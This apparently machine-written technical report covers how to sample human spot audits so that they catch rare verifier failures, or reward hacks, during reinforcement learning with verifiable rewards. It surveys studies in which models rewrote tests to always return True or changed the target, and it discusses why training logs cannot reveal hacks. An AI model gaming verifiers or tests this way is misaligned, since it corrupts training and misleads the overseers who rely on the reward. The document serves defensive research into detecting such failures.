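# Sampling and targeting human spot audits to detect rare verifier failures

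## What a spot audit samples and what it can show

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models using rewards set by an automatic check, called the verifier. The model responds to a prompt, the verifier accepts or rejects the output, and training makes outputs like the accepted ones more likely. Verifiers make mistakes, and sometimes accept an output that does not do what the task asked for. In a spot audit, people check a small selection of outputs, and their verdicts serve as the reference for whether each one is correct. Because people read slowly and a training run can produce hundreds of thousands of outputs, the practical questions are which few to check and how much the results can show about the rest.

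### Training on a verifier's word

A verifier can be very simple. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on the model that popularised the method, the model must put its final answer to a maths problem in a fixed place, such as a box, where a rule can check it. For code, the verifier runs the program on sample inputs and compares the results using unit tests. DeepSeek's developers avoided learned reward models for reasoning tasks because they had seen models game them in large-scale training. Others use language models as verifiers. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier error, covers all of these kinds.

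A common training algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which goes back to *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For each prompt the model produces a group of G outputs. Each output, with its full transcript, is a rollout. The verifier gives rollout *i* a reward *r* of 1 or 0, and the algorithm turns that reward into an advantage, the number that sets how strongly training reinforces the rollout. In the form that the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives:

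$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\ldots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\ldots,r_G)}$$

Suppose the group has 16 rollouts and the verifier accepts 8. The mean and standard deviation of the rewards are both 0.5, so each accepted rollout gets an advantage of +1 and each rejected one gets −1. If the verifier accepts only one of the 16, its advantage is about +3.9. If it accepts all 16, every reward equals the mean, so the prompt contributes nothing to the update.

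This formula uses only the verifier's verdicts, so a wrong output that passes the tests gets the same advantage as a right one in the same group. Gupta and Joshi observe that GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts.

### Accepting the wrong, rejecting the right

In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) give the verifier separate error rates for rejecting correct answers (false negatives) and accepting incorrect ones (false positives). Rule-based checkers for mathematics mostly make the first kind of error. In the measurements that Gupta and Joshi collect, at least 99% of the answers these checkers accepted were right, but on average they recognised only 86 to 93% of the right answers. A checker may reject "1/2", for example, because the answer key has "0.5". Unit tests tend to err the other way, since a program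 can pass every test and still fail on an input the tests don't cover.

A hack is a rollout that the verifier accepts although it fails the intended task. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) introduces an environment where this can happen. The model must combine a few given numbers into an expression that equals a target. It writes its solution in one file, and a second file holds the test. An honest rollout finds the expression, while a hack changes the target to something easy or rewrites the test so that it always returns True.

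That is blatant cheating, but the definition of a hack doesn't require cheating. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained small models on short Python exercises with about three tests each. The wrong programs that earned reward read as honest attempts with bugs, but they still count as hacks because training reinforces them too.

The focus here is on hacks more than on wrongly rejected outputs, partly because wrong acceptance can do more harm in training. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, deliberately introduced various errors into a verifier for decimal arithmetic that had made none, and the worst outcomes came from wrong acceptance. When the verifier rejected every right answer written in English, one model learned to answer in Chinese and kept improving, though later than it otherwise would have. When the verifier accepted any output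 containing the word "python", the model learned to write Python-like code followed by an invented result, and its true accuracy fell almost to zero. When the accepted word was "Certainly", accuracy only stalled below its normal level. Accuracy can also stall in a domain where the verifier rejects right answers, if the model has no way around the rejection.

The other, practical reason is that these audits sample only accepted rollouts, so auditors never see correct answers that the verifier rejected.

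### A batch with 200 hacks in it

This report's running example uses invented numbers. A laboratory collects 100,000 rollouts from a training run, 16 for each of 6,250 prompts. The verifier accepts 40,000 of them. Of these, 200 are hacks, clustered on 25 prompts with 8 hacks each.

The clustering is realistic. A fixed test suite that passes a particular wrong program will pass it every time, as Zhang stresses, so errors concentrate on the tasks with weak tests. The share of false positives was almost 44 percentage points higher on the training tasks that a check before training had marked as leaky than on the clean tasks.

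The laboratory also has a model judge, a second automatic checker (usually a language model) whose verdict does not affect the reward. The judge rejects 2,000 of the 40,000 accepted rollouts, which are called the flagged rollouts.

| Accepted rollouts | Number | Hacks | Hacks as a share of the row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the model judge | 2,000 | 120 | 6% |
| Not flagged | 38,000 | 80 | 0.21% |
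| All accepted | 40,000 | 200 | 0.5% |

Most flags are therefore false alarms, and 40% of the hacks carry no flag. In practice, nobody in the laboratory knows the values in the hacks column, and the auditors' job is to learn something about them.

"How often does the verifier get hacked?" has at least three answers for this batch, and people mix them up constantly:

- **Hacks per rollout** is 200 out of 100,000, or 0.2%. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, report this quantity under the name of hack rate.
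- **Hacked share** is 200 out of the 40,000 accepted rollouts, or 0.5%. It is what an audit of accepted rollouts measures. It is also one minus the verifier's precision, so the invented verifier, at 99.5%, is about as good as the rule-based maths checkers above.
- **False-positive rate** is the fraction of wrong outputs that the verifier accepts. If the verifier never rejects a right output, the batch holds 60,000 rejected wrong outputs and 200 accepted ones, and the rate is 200 out of 60,200, or 0.33%.

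Multiplying the hacked share by the share of rollouts the verifier accepted, which the log records exactly, gives the hacks per rollout (0.5% of 40% is 0.2%). The false-positive rate is harder to calculate because its denominator is the number of wrong outputs, which the log doesn't contain. If the verifier rejects a tenth of the right outputs, about 4,400 of the rejected rollouts were right and the rate becomes 0.36%.

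The gap between a verifier's false-positive rate and the hacked share, which is the fraction of accepted outputs that are wrong, can be large on hard prompts. Suppose a verifier accepts every right output and 1% of wrong ones. If the model solves 40% of its prompts, 100,000 rollouts give 40,000 right answers and 600 hacks, a hacked share of 1.5%. If the prompts are so hard that the model solves only 1% of them, the same verifier accepts 1,000 right answers and 990 hacks, so about half of the outputs that training reinforces are wrong. A laboratory that measured a false-positive rate of 1% on a benchmark would therefore still have to audit rollouts from its own run to learn its hacked share.

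### What the audit is for

The best rollouts for auditors to review depend on whether they want to find a failure, estimate how common it is, or correct the training.

An engineer who wants to know whether the verifier has a flaw needs only one confirmed hack, so she can choose which rollouts to audit. In the example, 100 flagged rollouts contain six hacks on average, compared with 0.5 in 100 drawn at random from all accepted rollouts, so the flagged ones are the better place to look. Once she understands one hack, she can check the other rollouts on the same prompt.

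To estimate the share of rollouts that are hacked, an auditor can't choose the sample freely and has to know each rollout's probability of entering it. If six of 100 flagged rollouts are hacks and the true hacked share is 0.5%, reporting 6% as the verifier's error rate overstates it by a factor of twelve.

Correcting the training is different again, because there the value of a label depends on how much it changes the next update. The single accepted rollout in a group of 16 had an advantage of +3.9, and one of eight accepted had +1. If the rollout is a hack, catching it matters far more in the group where it stands alone. Li and colleagues therefore send their audits to the prompts with the fewest accepted rollouts, and they note that an audit scheme built for low-variance estimation of the training signal sends them to prompts with many. Both choices are sensible for their own purpose,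 which is why it is a bad idea to design an audit before deciding what it is for. (Li and colleagues' audits use a strong verifier, a more reliable and more expensive automatic check, where a laboratory might use people.)

### Why the training log is not enough

Human labels are expensive, so it would be nice to detect hacks without them. A training run produces a detailed log, and hacks may leave some trace in it, such as a kink in the reward curve or an odd pattern in the gradients.

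Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove that no such trace can be relied on. They define the training record broadly, to include every prompt, rollout and verdict, the model's parameters, probabilities and gradients, and anything computable from these. They then compare a world in which every output the verifier accepts is correct with one in which some accepted outputs are wrong. Proposition 4.1 states that the training record has the same probability distribution in both.

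The proof follows training step by step. Both worlds start from the same model and use the same random numbers, so they draw the same first prompt and the same first rollout. The verifier is the same program in both, so it returns the same verdict, and the algorithm makes the same update. The two models are then still identical, and the same argument applies to every later step. Whether the rollout was actually correct never enters the computation. A monitor that checks the record for hacks will therefore raise an alarm equally often in both worlds, so its detection rate equals its false-alarm rate, even with a longer log from the same verifier.

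Even with the information that hacks exist, the monitor can't identify them. By a companion result (Proposition 4.2), for any accepted output, some way of labeling outputs right or wrong is consistent with all the verdicts but means that the monitor misclassifies that output at least half the time.

The theorem is close to trivial once stated, and it is easy to read too much into it. Moya and colleagues assume that the verifier and the distribution of prompts stay fixed, and that the only labels come from the verifier. They also assume that the verifier accepts every right output, though dropping this last assumption does not help the monitor. Most importantly, the theorem rules out only a guarantee that holds for every assignment of right and wrong consistent with the verdicts. Someone who understands the task can discard most of those assignments. For example, a Countdown rollout that rewrites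 the test to return True is a hack on any reasonable reading of the task. A person or a decent model judge can see that from the transcript, but only because they know what the task was, which the verdicts don't show. How far to trust the judge is another question about correctness, and answering it also requires labels.

A small experiment in the same work shows how a training run can look successful in the log when most of its outputs are wrong. A language model had to replace the digits of a sequence according to given rules, and the verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint that was right in those two digits and wrong in the earlier ones. The researchers first fine-tuned the model on a mixture of right answers, hacks and failures, and then ran 20 rounds of GRPO. On test prompts, the verifier ended up accepting 99.4% of the outputs, but only 2.2% were correct.

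An audit label helps distinguish the two worlds by ruling out every assignment that disagrees with it about the audited rollout. Strictly speaking, it rules out nothing else, so to generalize from a few hundred labels to 40,000 accepted rollouts, the auditors need either a random sample or an argument that other rollouts fail in the same way. The labels must also be accurate, but auditors overlook some hacks, and more thorough automatic tests make errors too. Using rules that people had settled, Zhang reviewed all 2,821 rewarded outputs that a far larger test suite had rejected and found that only 47.57% were verifiably wrong code.

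### Why half a percent is worth looking for

A hacked share of 0.5% might be harmless in a fixed set of outputs, but it can grow during training because the model produces its own next batch.

For an idealised, continuous version of training, Moya and colleagues trace changes in the hacked share of accepted outputs to two effects. First, hacks contribute to each update in proportion to their share, which pushes the share up, weakly while hacks are rare and more strongly as they spread. Second, updates from correct outputs also affect how often the model hacks. If an update that makes correct outputs more likely relative to rejected ones happens to favour hacks even more, the hacked share rises. If it favours hacks less than correct outputs by a large enough margin, the share falls. In toy problems, correctness rose along with the reward when the hacked share started at 10%, rose and later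 declined when it started at 30%, and declined throughout when it started at 50%.

Experiments with language models have also had mixed results on whether rare hacks become common during training. Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned models on example solutions, about 1.2% of which were hacks, and then trained them by reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B almost never hacked at first, but their hacking peaked at 80 to 90% of rollouts. Llama-3.1-8B, trained the same way, stayed near zero. In Zhang's experiments, where the hacks were ordinary bugs, hacking did not grow over 400 steps in any of three models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters.

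Egashira and colleagues found that initially rare phrases that triggered a false acceptance could spread along with the correct work around them if they tended to accompany right answers, but became rarer still if they tended to accompany wrong ones. This may partly explain why some rare hacks take over and others die out. A hack's frequency in one batch does not show which will happen, so a laboratory that found a rate of 0.5% this week would have to audit again after further training to know whether the figure still holds.

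## How many random audits it takes to find one rare failure

In the running example, one accepted rollout in 200 is a hack. A random sample of 200 contains one hack on average, but some samples contain two or three, and about 37% contain none. The auditors need roughly 600 rollouts for a 95% chance of drawing at least one hack. They need more if they sometimes overlook a hack, or if they read all the outputs for a prompt together.

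### The basic calculation

Let *p* be the hacked share, and suppose that the auditors draw *n* accepted rollouts at random and recognise every hack they read. A single draw misses the hacks with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* independent draws all miss them with probability (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. So:

$$P(\text{at least one hack}) = 1-(1-p)^n$$

With a hacked share of 0.5%, 100 audits give a 39% chance of finding a hack and 200 give 63%. To plan an audit, choose the confidence *C* that you want, set the formula equal to it and solve for *n*, rounding up:

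$$n = \frac{\ln(1-C)}{\ln(1-p)}$$

| Hacked share | Audits for 95% confidence | Audits for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.5% | 598 | 919 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 |

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, and ln(0.05) is almost exactly −3. The sample size is therefore about 3/*p* for 95% confidence and about 4.6/*p* for 99%. Going from 95% to 99% takes only about 50% more audits, while finding a hack that is ten times rarer takes ten times as many.

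The laboratory doesn't know the true share of hacked rollouts, so it sets *p* in the formula to the smallest share it would be unhappy to miss. An audit of 598 rollouts, planned for a share of 0.5%, would almost certainly find a hack if the true share were 1%. If the true share were 0.1%, the audit would have a 45% chance of finding one.

### Why the size of the batch hardly matters

The formula treats the draws as independent, as if the auditors put each rollout back before drawing the next. In reality they don't read the same rollout twice, so every correct one they read leaves a slightly smaller pile with the same number of hacks in it. The hypergeometric distribution describes this kind of sampling. For a batch of *N* accepted rollouts with *K* hacks among them:

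$$P(\text{no hack in } n) = \prod_{i=0}^{n-1}\frac{N-K-i}{N-i}$$

In the running example, the first draw misses with probability 39,800/40,000, or 99.50%. If the first 593 draws all miss, the 594th misses with probability 39,207/39,407, or 99.49%. Removing audited items from the pile barely changes the probability, so the required sample falls only from 598 audits to 594.

A batch ten times larger with the same hacked share needs 598 audits, and a batch ten times smaller needs 556. Checking a fixed percentage of outputs is therefore less reliable for smaller batches. Checking 1% of the 40,000 accepted rollouts means 400 audits and an 87% chance of finding a hack, while checking 1% of a batch of 4,000 means 40 audits and an 18% chance, even though the hacked share is the same.

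Batch size matters when the batch contains only a handful of hacks. In the running example, a share of 0.01% would be four hacks, and the auditors would need about 21,085 audits to have a 95% chance of finding one, not the 29,956 in the table. If the batch contained a single hack, they would have to read 38,000 of the 40,000 rollouts for the same chance.

### Discovery sampling in financial audits

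Financial auditors call this calculation discovery sampling, and use it when they expect errors to be rare and want to know whether the error rate exceeds some limit. The US Defense Contract Audit Agency (DCAA), which audits military contractors, gives an example in its *Attribute Sampling Policy* (2010). An auditor wants to know whether a contractor explains its corrections to timesheets, of which there were 2,798 in the year. The agency requires 90% confidence, and the auditor sets a "critical error rate" of 5%. The sample is 45 corrections, which matches the formula above (ln 0.1 divided by ln 0.95 is 44.9).

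In that illustration the auditor found that 10 of the 45 corrections had no explanation, so the failure was not rare. In the running example, where the failure rate is half a percent, the same 45 audits would have only a one-in-five chance of finding a hack. A sample large enough for accounting can be far too small for a verifier, so a laboratory has to put its own error rate into the formula.

Other accounting rules transfer better to verifier audits. DCAA requires audit reports to describe the population sampled and the sampling method, and to state whether the auditor projected the result to that population. *Audit Sampling*, a guide from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, limits the projection to the population from which the sample came. Under the guide, if a company changes a control procedure halfway through the year, the auditor should decide whether to take one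 sample across the whole period or a separate sample for each procedure. A laboratory that patches its verifier halfway through a run faces the same decision, because random audits of rollouts from before the patch provide no direct evidence about the patched verifier.

### What an empty sample establishes

If auditors read 598 random rollouts and find no hacks, the best-fitting estimate of the hacked share is zero, but this doesn't show that the verifier is perfect. The usual margin of error would also be zero, because it is calculated from the estimated standard deviation. According to a National Academies Press text on statistics in auditing, that standard deviation is zero when a sample contains no errors.

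The detection formula can supply an upper limit instead. Take the largest hacked share at which an empty sample would still have had a 5% chance of occurring, and solve for it:

$$p_{\text{upper}} = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation on the right is the rule of three. Hanley and Lippman-Hand made it widely known in medicine with a 1983 paper in *JAMA*, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* One of their examples concerns a contrast agent, which radiologists give to patients before a scan. The standard agent causes a serious reaction in about 15 of every 10,000 patients. A report on a new agent describes 167 patients, none of whom reacted. By the rule of three, the new agent's rate could still be as high as 3/167, or 1.8%, which is twelve times the standard agent's rate. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues made the same point to surgeons in *Probability of adverse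 events that have not yet occurred* (1995), reporting that some were claiming zero mortality or even zero complications for their series of keyhole operations.

For 598 audits, the rule of three gives 0.502% and the exact formula gives 0.500%, a negligible difference. The difference is larger in small samples. With 30 audits the two limits are 10% and 9.5%, and with 10 they are 30% and 25.9%. In a published reply to a later article on the rule, Browne proposed using 3/(*n* + 1.7), which people could still work out without a computer. For 10 audits it gives 25.6%.

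If the auditors do find a hack, the upper limit rises, and accountants have printed tables for this. In McGraw Hill's *Sample Evaluation Table for 5 Percent Risk of Overreliance*, which comes from the accountants' institute, no errors in 500 items gives an upper limit of 0.6%, and one error gives 1.0%. (Rules for accepting a batch despite a few failures, or for auditing one batch after another, build on the same arithmetic.)

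The 95% means that if the true share were 0.5% or more, at most about one audit in 20 of this size would find no failures. It is not the probability that the share is below 0.5%. To calculate that probability, the laboratory has to state what it believed before the audit as a prior distribution over *p*.

A beta distribution makes this easy. A Beta(*a*, *b*) prior is roughly equivalent to having already found *a* hacks in *a* + *b* audits, and *n* clean audits turn it into Beta(*a*, *b* + *n*). The table shows the result of 598 clean audits under three priors.

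| Prior for the hacked share | Prior mean | Mean after the audit | 95% probability that the share is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1), all values equally likely | 50% | 0.17% | 0.50% |
| Beta(1, 199) | 0.5% | 0.13% | 0.38% |
| Beta(0.5, 99.5) | 0.5% | 0.07% | 0.28% |

The uniform prior reproduces the rule of three almost exactly, which is one reason people find it attractive. But it implies that the laboratory saw a 50% chance that most accepted outputs were wrong. The other two priors are more sensible, but they give noticeably different answers even though they have the same mean. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, also found that the choice of prior changed the answer for the contrast agent. They chose a prior centred on the old agent's risk, with a 95% chance that the new agent's risk was less than five times as high.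 After 167 patients without a reaction, their 95% upper limit was 0.11%, compared with 1.8% from the rule of three.

They conclude that analysts should use everything they know and report the whole distribution. That is reasonable for a drug, because its properties don't change. But a model in training changes from week to week, and a prior based on last month's clean audit could be badly out of date if the model has since learned to hack. The better default for auditing a training run seems to be 3/*n*, with any lower figure shown next to the prior that produced it.

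### Auditors who overlook hacks

So far we have assumed that an auditor who reads a hack recognises it. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, says that anyone reading a claim that no harm occurred should ask how many patients were studied, for how long, and how thorough the methods of detecting harm were. The same questions apply to a claim that an audit found no hacks.

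Let *s* be the auditor sensitivity, the probability that an auditor who examines a hack recognises it. Each audit now finds a hack with probability *sp* instead of *p*, so *sp* takes the place of *p* in the formula:

$$n = \frac{\ln(1-C)}{\ln(1-sp)}$$

With a sensitivity of 80% and a hacked share of 0.5%, the laboratory needs 748 audits instead of 598. If it sticks to 598, its chance of finding a hack drops from 95% to 91%, and the upper limit on the hacked share when the audits find no hacks rises from 0.50% to 0.62%.

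For detection, a second reader's time is better spent on new rollouts than on rereading the first reader's. If two people read every rollout and miss hacks independently, their joint sensitivity is 96% and the required sample shrinks to 623 rollouts, but that takes 1,246 readings. One person can get the same chance of detection by reading 748 rollouts once each.

The weak point is the assumption that the 80% sensitivity applies to every kind of hack. Suppose the auditors always spot a program that rewrites its own tests but never spot a certain kind of numerical bug. Their average sensitivity over a mixture of the two might well be 80%, but if this run produces only the bug, their sensitivity is zero and no sample is large enough. Testing auditors on planted hacks therefore measures their sensitivity only to the kinds of hack that were planted.

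### Auditors who report hacks that aren't there

Now suppose the auditors also make the opposite mistake and report 0.5% of correct rollouts as hacks. Correct rollouts outnumber hacks by 199 to 1, so even at this low rate, the auditors can expect to report about 3.7 false hacks and 3.0 real ones among 748 audited rollouts. Only 45% of the reported hacks are then real.

This also undermines the detection test. Even if the batch contained no hacks, the chance of at least one report in 748 audits would be about 98%, so a laboratory that treats any report as proof of a flaw in the verifier would nearly always conclude that there is one.

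There are only about seven reports to check. A second auditor with the same error rates, working independently, would confirm 80% of the real hacks and 0.5% of the false ones, leaving a confirmed set that is over 99% real. But a hack now counts only if both auditors catch it, so the combined sensitivity falls to 64% and the sample grows to 935. Where possible, it is better to settle a report by demonstration, for instance by running the program on an input where it fails. This also avoids the risk that both auditors misread an ambiguous task in the same way. *Audit Sampling* recommends defining errors in concrete terms before sampling, for example as "a paid invoice that has not been stamped 'Paid'" rather than as a lack of effective cancellation.

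If nobody rechecks the reports, the laboratory can still correct the overall rate, provided that it knows how often its auditors err. Write *a* for the share of audited rollouts that they report as hacks and *f* for their false-alarm rate:

$$p = \frac{a-f}{s-f}$$

In the example, *a* is about 0.9%, and the formula gives the true hacked share of 0.5%. But if the laboratory wrongly believes that the false-alarm rate *f* is 0.8%, it calculates a hacked share of 0.12%. When the false-alarm rate is about as large as the hacked share, a small error in *f* causes a large error in the estimate.

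Measuring a false-alarm rate that precisely is also a zero-numerator problem, and agreement between auditors doesn't solve it. In *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, Xin (2026) had two people label the same 200 maths answers, and they agreed on every one. Xin calls this agreement higher than expected for a task with ambiguous cases, and adds that it doesn't rule out a bias that both people share. Even if we accept the result, by the rule of three, no disagreements in 200 answers is consistent with a disagreement rate of up to 1.5%, three times the hacked share in the running example.

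An upper limit can also mislead in the other direction, by making a danger look smaller. Winkler and colleagues took up the subject after Smith's newborn daughter became the first to test positive in a screening programme for rare metabolic disorders, following about 13,000 correct negatives. If the test's false-positive rate is set at the rule-of-three limit, 3/13,000, the chance that she had the disorder is just under 2%. With the mean of their posterior distribution, 1/14,000, the chance is 5.3%. A laboratory that judges a reported hack by its auditors' worst plausible false-alarm rate will dismiss real hacks for the same reason.

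### Hacks that share a prompt

In the running example, each affected prompt has eight hacks. This clustering doesn't change the auditors' chance of finding a hack if they draw individual rollouts at random from the whole batch. Only the number of hacks and the number of rollouts enter the calculation, so 594 audits are still enough.

Clustering matters when the auditors draw prompts and read every accepted rollout on each. The sample size then depends on the number of affected prompts, which is 25 in 6,250, or 0.4%. The hypergeometric formula gives 705 prompts for a 95% chance of including an affected one. At an average of 6.4 accepted rollouts per prompt, the auditors would read about 4,500 rollouts, more than seven times as many as before. Most of the extra reading is wasted, because once an auditor has found one hack on a prompt, the other seven don't help establish whether hacks exist,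 and reading several rollouts on a prompt without hacks rules out only that prompt.

A laboratory can draw a clustered sample by accident. Suppose the log lists rollouts prompt by prompt, and someone audits 594 consecutive accepted rollouts from a random starting point. These come from only about 93 prompts. If the affected prompts are scattered through the log, the chance of reaching one is about 31%, even though 594 is the number of audits the formula gives.

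How clustered are verifier errors in practice? Xin measured this on 24,998 groups of eight outputs that a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, wrote for maths problems. The measure was the intraclass correlation ρ. It is 0 if errors fall on outputs without regard to the prompt, and 1 if the outputs in a group are always all misjudged or all judged correctly. A standard formula from survey statistics converts it into the number of independent outputs that a group of *k* is worth:

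$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

The estimate of ρ was 0.530, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.500 to 0.560, so eight outputs for one prompt carried about as much information on the verifier's error rate as 1.70 independent ones. The invented hacks in the running example have a similar correlation, 0.47 over all 16 rollouts per prompt, so 16 rollouts for one prompt carry about as much information as two independent ones.

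The correlation also depended heavily on the form of the answer: it was about zero for answers with units or percent signs, 0.47 for fractions and 0.69 for square roots. A larger model, Qwen2.5-7B, had a higher overall correlation of 0.657, but Xin treats that as preliminary because the run was incomplete and the model was compressed. Small samples are unreliable here as well. For answers that were large numbers, the estimate was 0.0 after 29 groups and 0.660 after 243.

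Xin warns that some of the correlation may come from the difficulty of the prompts rather than from the verifier, since a verifier may err more often on hard problems than on easy ones. This hardly matters for planning an audit, because an eighth output that resembles the other seven on its prompt is redundant whatever the cause. A more serious limitation is that Xin computed the errors from the verdicts of rule-based checkers, without human labels, and didn't separate wrong acceptances from wrong rejections, which are most of the errors such checkers make. The figure of 0.53 is therefore decent evidence that verifier errors cluster by prompt, but it isn't suitable for planning a search for hacks. Zhang's results on leaky tests are better evidence for that purpose because they concern wrong acceptances.

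### Prompts, rollouts and reviewer hours

There is still a good argument for auditing whole prompts. An auditor has to understand the task and what the tests check before she can judge a rollout, but she only has to do this once per prompt. Whether the time saved is worth it depends on how long each part takes. Suppose understanding a prompt takes eight minutes and reading each rollout takes two.

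Auditing the 594 random rollouts then takes at most 99 hours. Auditing every rollout on the 705 prompts takes 244 hours, with 94 spent understanding the prompts and 150 reading the rollouts. Random rollouts take much less time here because hacks are so common on the affected prompts that auditors don't need to read every rollout.

If each of the 25 affected prompts has one hack instead of eight, the batch contains only 25 hacks, and the auditors need to check 4,516 random rollouts. This takes up to 753 hours if they have to work out the task afresh each time, though sorting the sample by prompt would save some of that. Auditing 705 whole prompts still takes 244 hours, because the number of affected prompts hasn't changed, and is now clearly the better plan. Auditing whole prompts is therefore worth considering when each affected prompt has few hacks and the tasks are slow to understand.

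If auditors catch only 80% of the failures they review, the required sample rises to 748 rollouts, which take about 125 hours to audit at ten minutes each. Xin obtained human labels for 5,556 maths answers and Zhang reviewed 2,821 programs, so human checks on this scale are feasible for short outputs. But if a rollout records hours of work by an agent and takes an hour to review, the basic sample of 594 would take one person about 15 weeks of full-time work.

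Random audits quickly become impractical as hacks get rarer. To have a 95% chance of finding a hack that makes up 0.01% of a very large batch, auditors would need to review 29,956 random samples, which would take about 5,000 hours at ten minutes each. Nobody is likely to pay for that, so a laboratory worried about failures this rare needs a way to choose which samples to review.

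## Accepting or rejecting successive batches

A training run keeps producing new rollouts, so the laboratory needs a rule for deciding after each audit whether to carry on or to stop and fix something. Factories have long used such rules. Two Bell System engineers set out an economical one in *A Method of Sampling Inspection* (Dodge and Romig, 1929) and published tables for it in *Single Sampling and Double Sampling Inspection Tables* (1941). In the later work, they stress that the number of defects in a sample "serves to indicate what action should be taken", not to estimate the quality of the batch.

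### An acceptance plan and its two risks

The simplest plan uses two numbers, *n* and *c*. The auditors read *n* random rollouts from the batch, accept the batch if they find at most *c* hacks, and otherwise reject it. For example, if *n* is 598 and *c* is 0, they reject the batch at the first hack, which gives them a 95% chance of rejecting a batch in which 0.5% of the rollouts are hacks.

That plan accepts a batch with a hacked share of 0.5% only 5% of the time, but it also rejects many good batches. If the laboratory considers a share of 0.1% acceptable, the plan still has a 45% chance of rejecting a batch with that share, because that is the chance of finding a hack in it.

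Allowing a few hacks fixes this, at the price of a larger sample. For small shares, the Poisson distribution gives a good approximation to the chance of acceptance:

$$P(\text{accept}) = \sum_{k=0}^{c} \frac{e^{-np}(np)^k}{k!}$$

A plan's operating characteristic curve plots its probability of accepting a batch against the batch's hacked share *p*. To design a plan that accepts batches with *p* = 0.1% and rejects those with *p* = 0.5%, with at most a 5% error each way, we can try each acceptance number *c* in turn and find the number of audits *n* at which the plan accepts a 0.5% batch 5% of the time. With *c* = 3, that takes 1,551 audits, but the plan still rejects 7.2% of the 0.1% batches. With *c* = 4, it takes 1,831 audits and the plan rejects 3.9% of them, so this is the smallest plan that meets both error limits.

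| Hacked share | Accepted with 598 audits, *c* = 0 | Accepted with 1,831 audits, *c* = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 74% | 99.7% |
| 0.1% | 55% | 96% |
| 0.2% | 30% | 69% |
| 0.3% | 17% | 36% |
| 0.5% | 5% | 5% |
| 1% | 0.2% | under 0.01% |

Quality engineers call the chance of rejecting a good batch the producer's risk and the chance of accepting a bad one the consumer's risk. At ten minutes an audit, cutting the producer's risk from 45% to 4% increases the audit time from 100 hours to 305. The plan provides no guarantee for batches between the two design values, and it accepts a batch at 0.2% more often than not.

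Both risk figures hold only if auditors recognise every hack. If they recognise only 80%, a batch with a hack rate of 0.5% appears to have a rate of 0.4%, and the larger plan accepts it 15% of the time instead of 5%.

### What a lot is in training

Dodge and Romig call a batch a "lot", and they say every piece in it should come from a common source under essentially the same conditions. In training, at least three things could count as a lot.

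A batch can be one step, meaning a single update of the model. All of a step's rollouts come from the same weights, but there are few of them. If the 40,000 accepted rollouts in the running example came from 100 steps, each step would supply 400, far fewer than the 1,831 audits the plan needs. A batch can also be the rollouts from one environment, meaning a family of tasks with its own verifier. These rollouts tend to share whatever flaw the tests have, and rejecting the batch means stopping training on that environment until someone has repaired the tests. Finally, a batch can be every rollout since the last checkpoint, which is the last saved copy of the model. Rejecting that batch means going back to that copy.

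A factory can hold a lot until inspection is finished, but rollouts normally update the model within minutes, so the laboratory has to delay the update or be able to undo it. Hald (1978), in *On the Statistical Theory of Sampling Inspection by Attributes*, uses "rejection" for any action taken on a lot that is not accepted, and a laboratory should decide which action it means before choosing *n* and *c*. For most purposes, the rollouts from one environment between two checkpoints look like the most useful lot, since there are enough of them to sample and a rejection points to a particular verifier.

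### Stopping an audit early

If the first thousand rollouts contain no hacks, reading another 831 seems wasteful. Dodge and Romig's double sampling plans let the auditors stop early. The auditors accept the batch if a first sample has at most *c₁* defects and reject it if the sample has more than *c₂*. Otherwise, they take a second sample and accept the batch if the two samples together have at most *c₂* defects.

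For the laboratory's two targets, a double plan with two samples of 1,031 each, *c₁* = 1 and *c₂* = 4 keeps both risks just under 5%. A batch with a 0.1% failure rate needs the second sample 27% of the time. Dodge and Romig found that double sampling generally reduced inspection by more than 10%, and by up to 50%, though interruptions and extra handling often made single sampling cheaper overall. They also noticed that people like plans that give a batch a second chance.

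*Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Wald, 1945) extends the idea to a test that can stop after any observation. The auditors keep a running likelihood ratio, which is the probability of their results if the share is 0.5% divided by the probability if it is 0.1%. The ratio starts at 1. Each hack multiplies it by 5 (0.5% over 0.1%), and each correct rollout by 0.995/0.999, or about 0.996. For error rates of about 5%, the auditors reject the batch when the ratio reaches 19, which is 0.95/0.05, and accept it when the ratio falls to 1/19.

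Auditors accept the batch after 734 audits without a hack. Each hack they find postpones acceptance by about 402 audits. They reject the batch if they find two hacks in the first 70 audits, three in the first 472 or four in the first 874.

| Plan | Average audits at 0.1% | Average audits at 0.5% | Most audits possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single | 1,831 | 1,831 | 1,831 |
| Double | 1,311 | 1,421 | 2,062 |
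| Sequential | about 1,150 | about 800 | no limit |

Wald and Wolfowitz proved that no other test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average when the share equals one of the two design values. The guarantee doesn't cover shares in between, where the ratio can drift for a long time without reaching either limit, so a laboratory would want to cap the number of audits. Military inspection tables group the observations as a compromise. Hald and Møller (1976) explain in *Multiple Sampling Plans of Given Strength for the Poisson* that the tables' seven-stage plans come from fitting a sequential test to a single plan, with each stage a quarter of the single plan's size.

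### Checking a rejected batch in full

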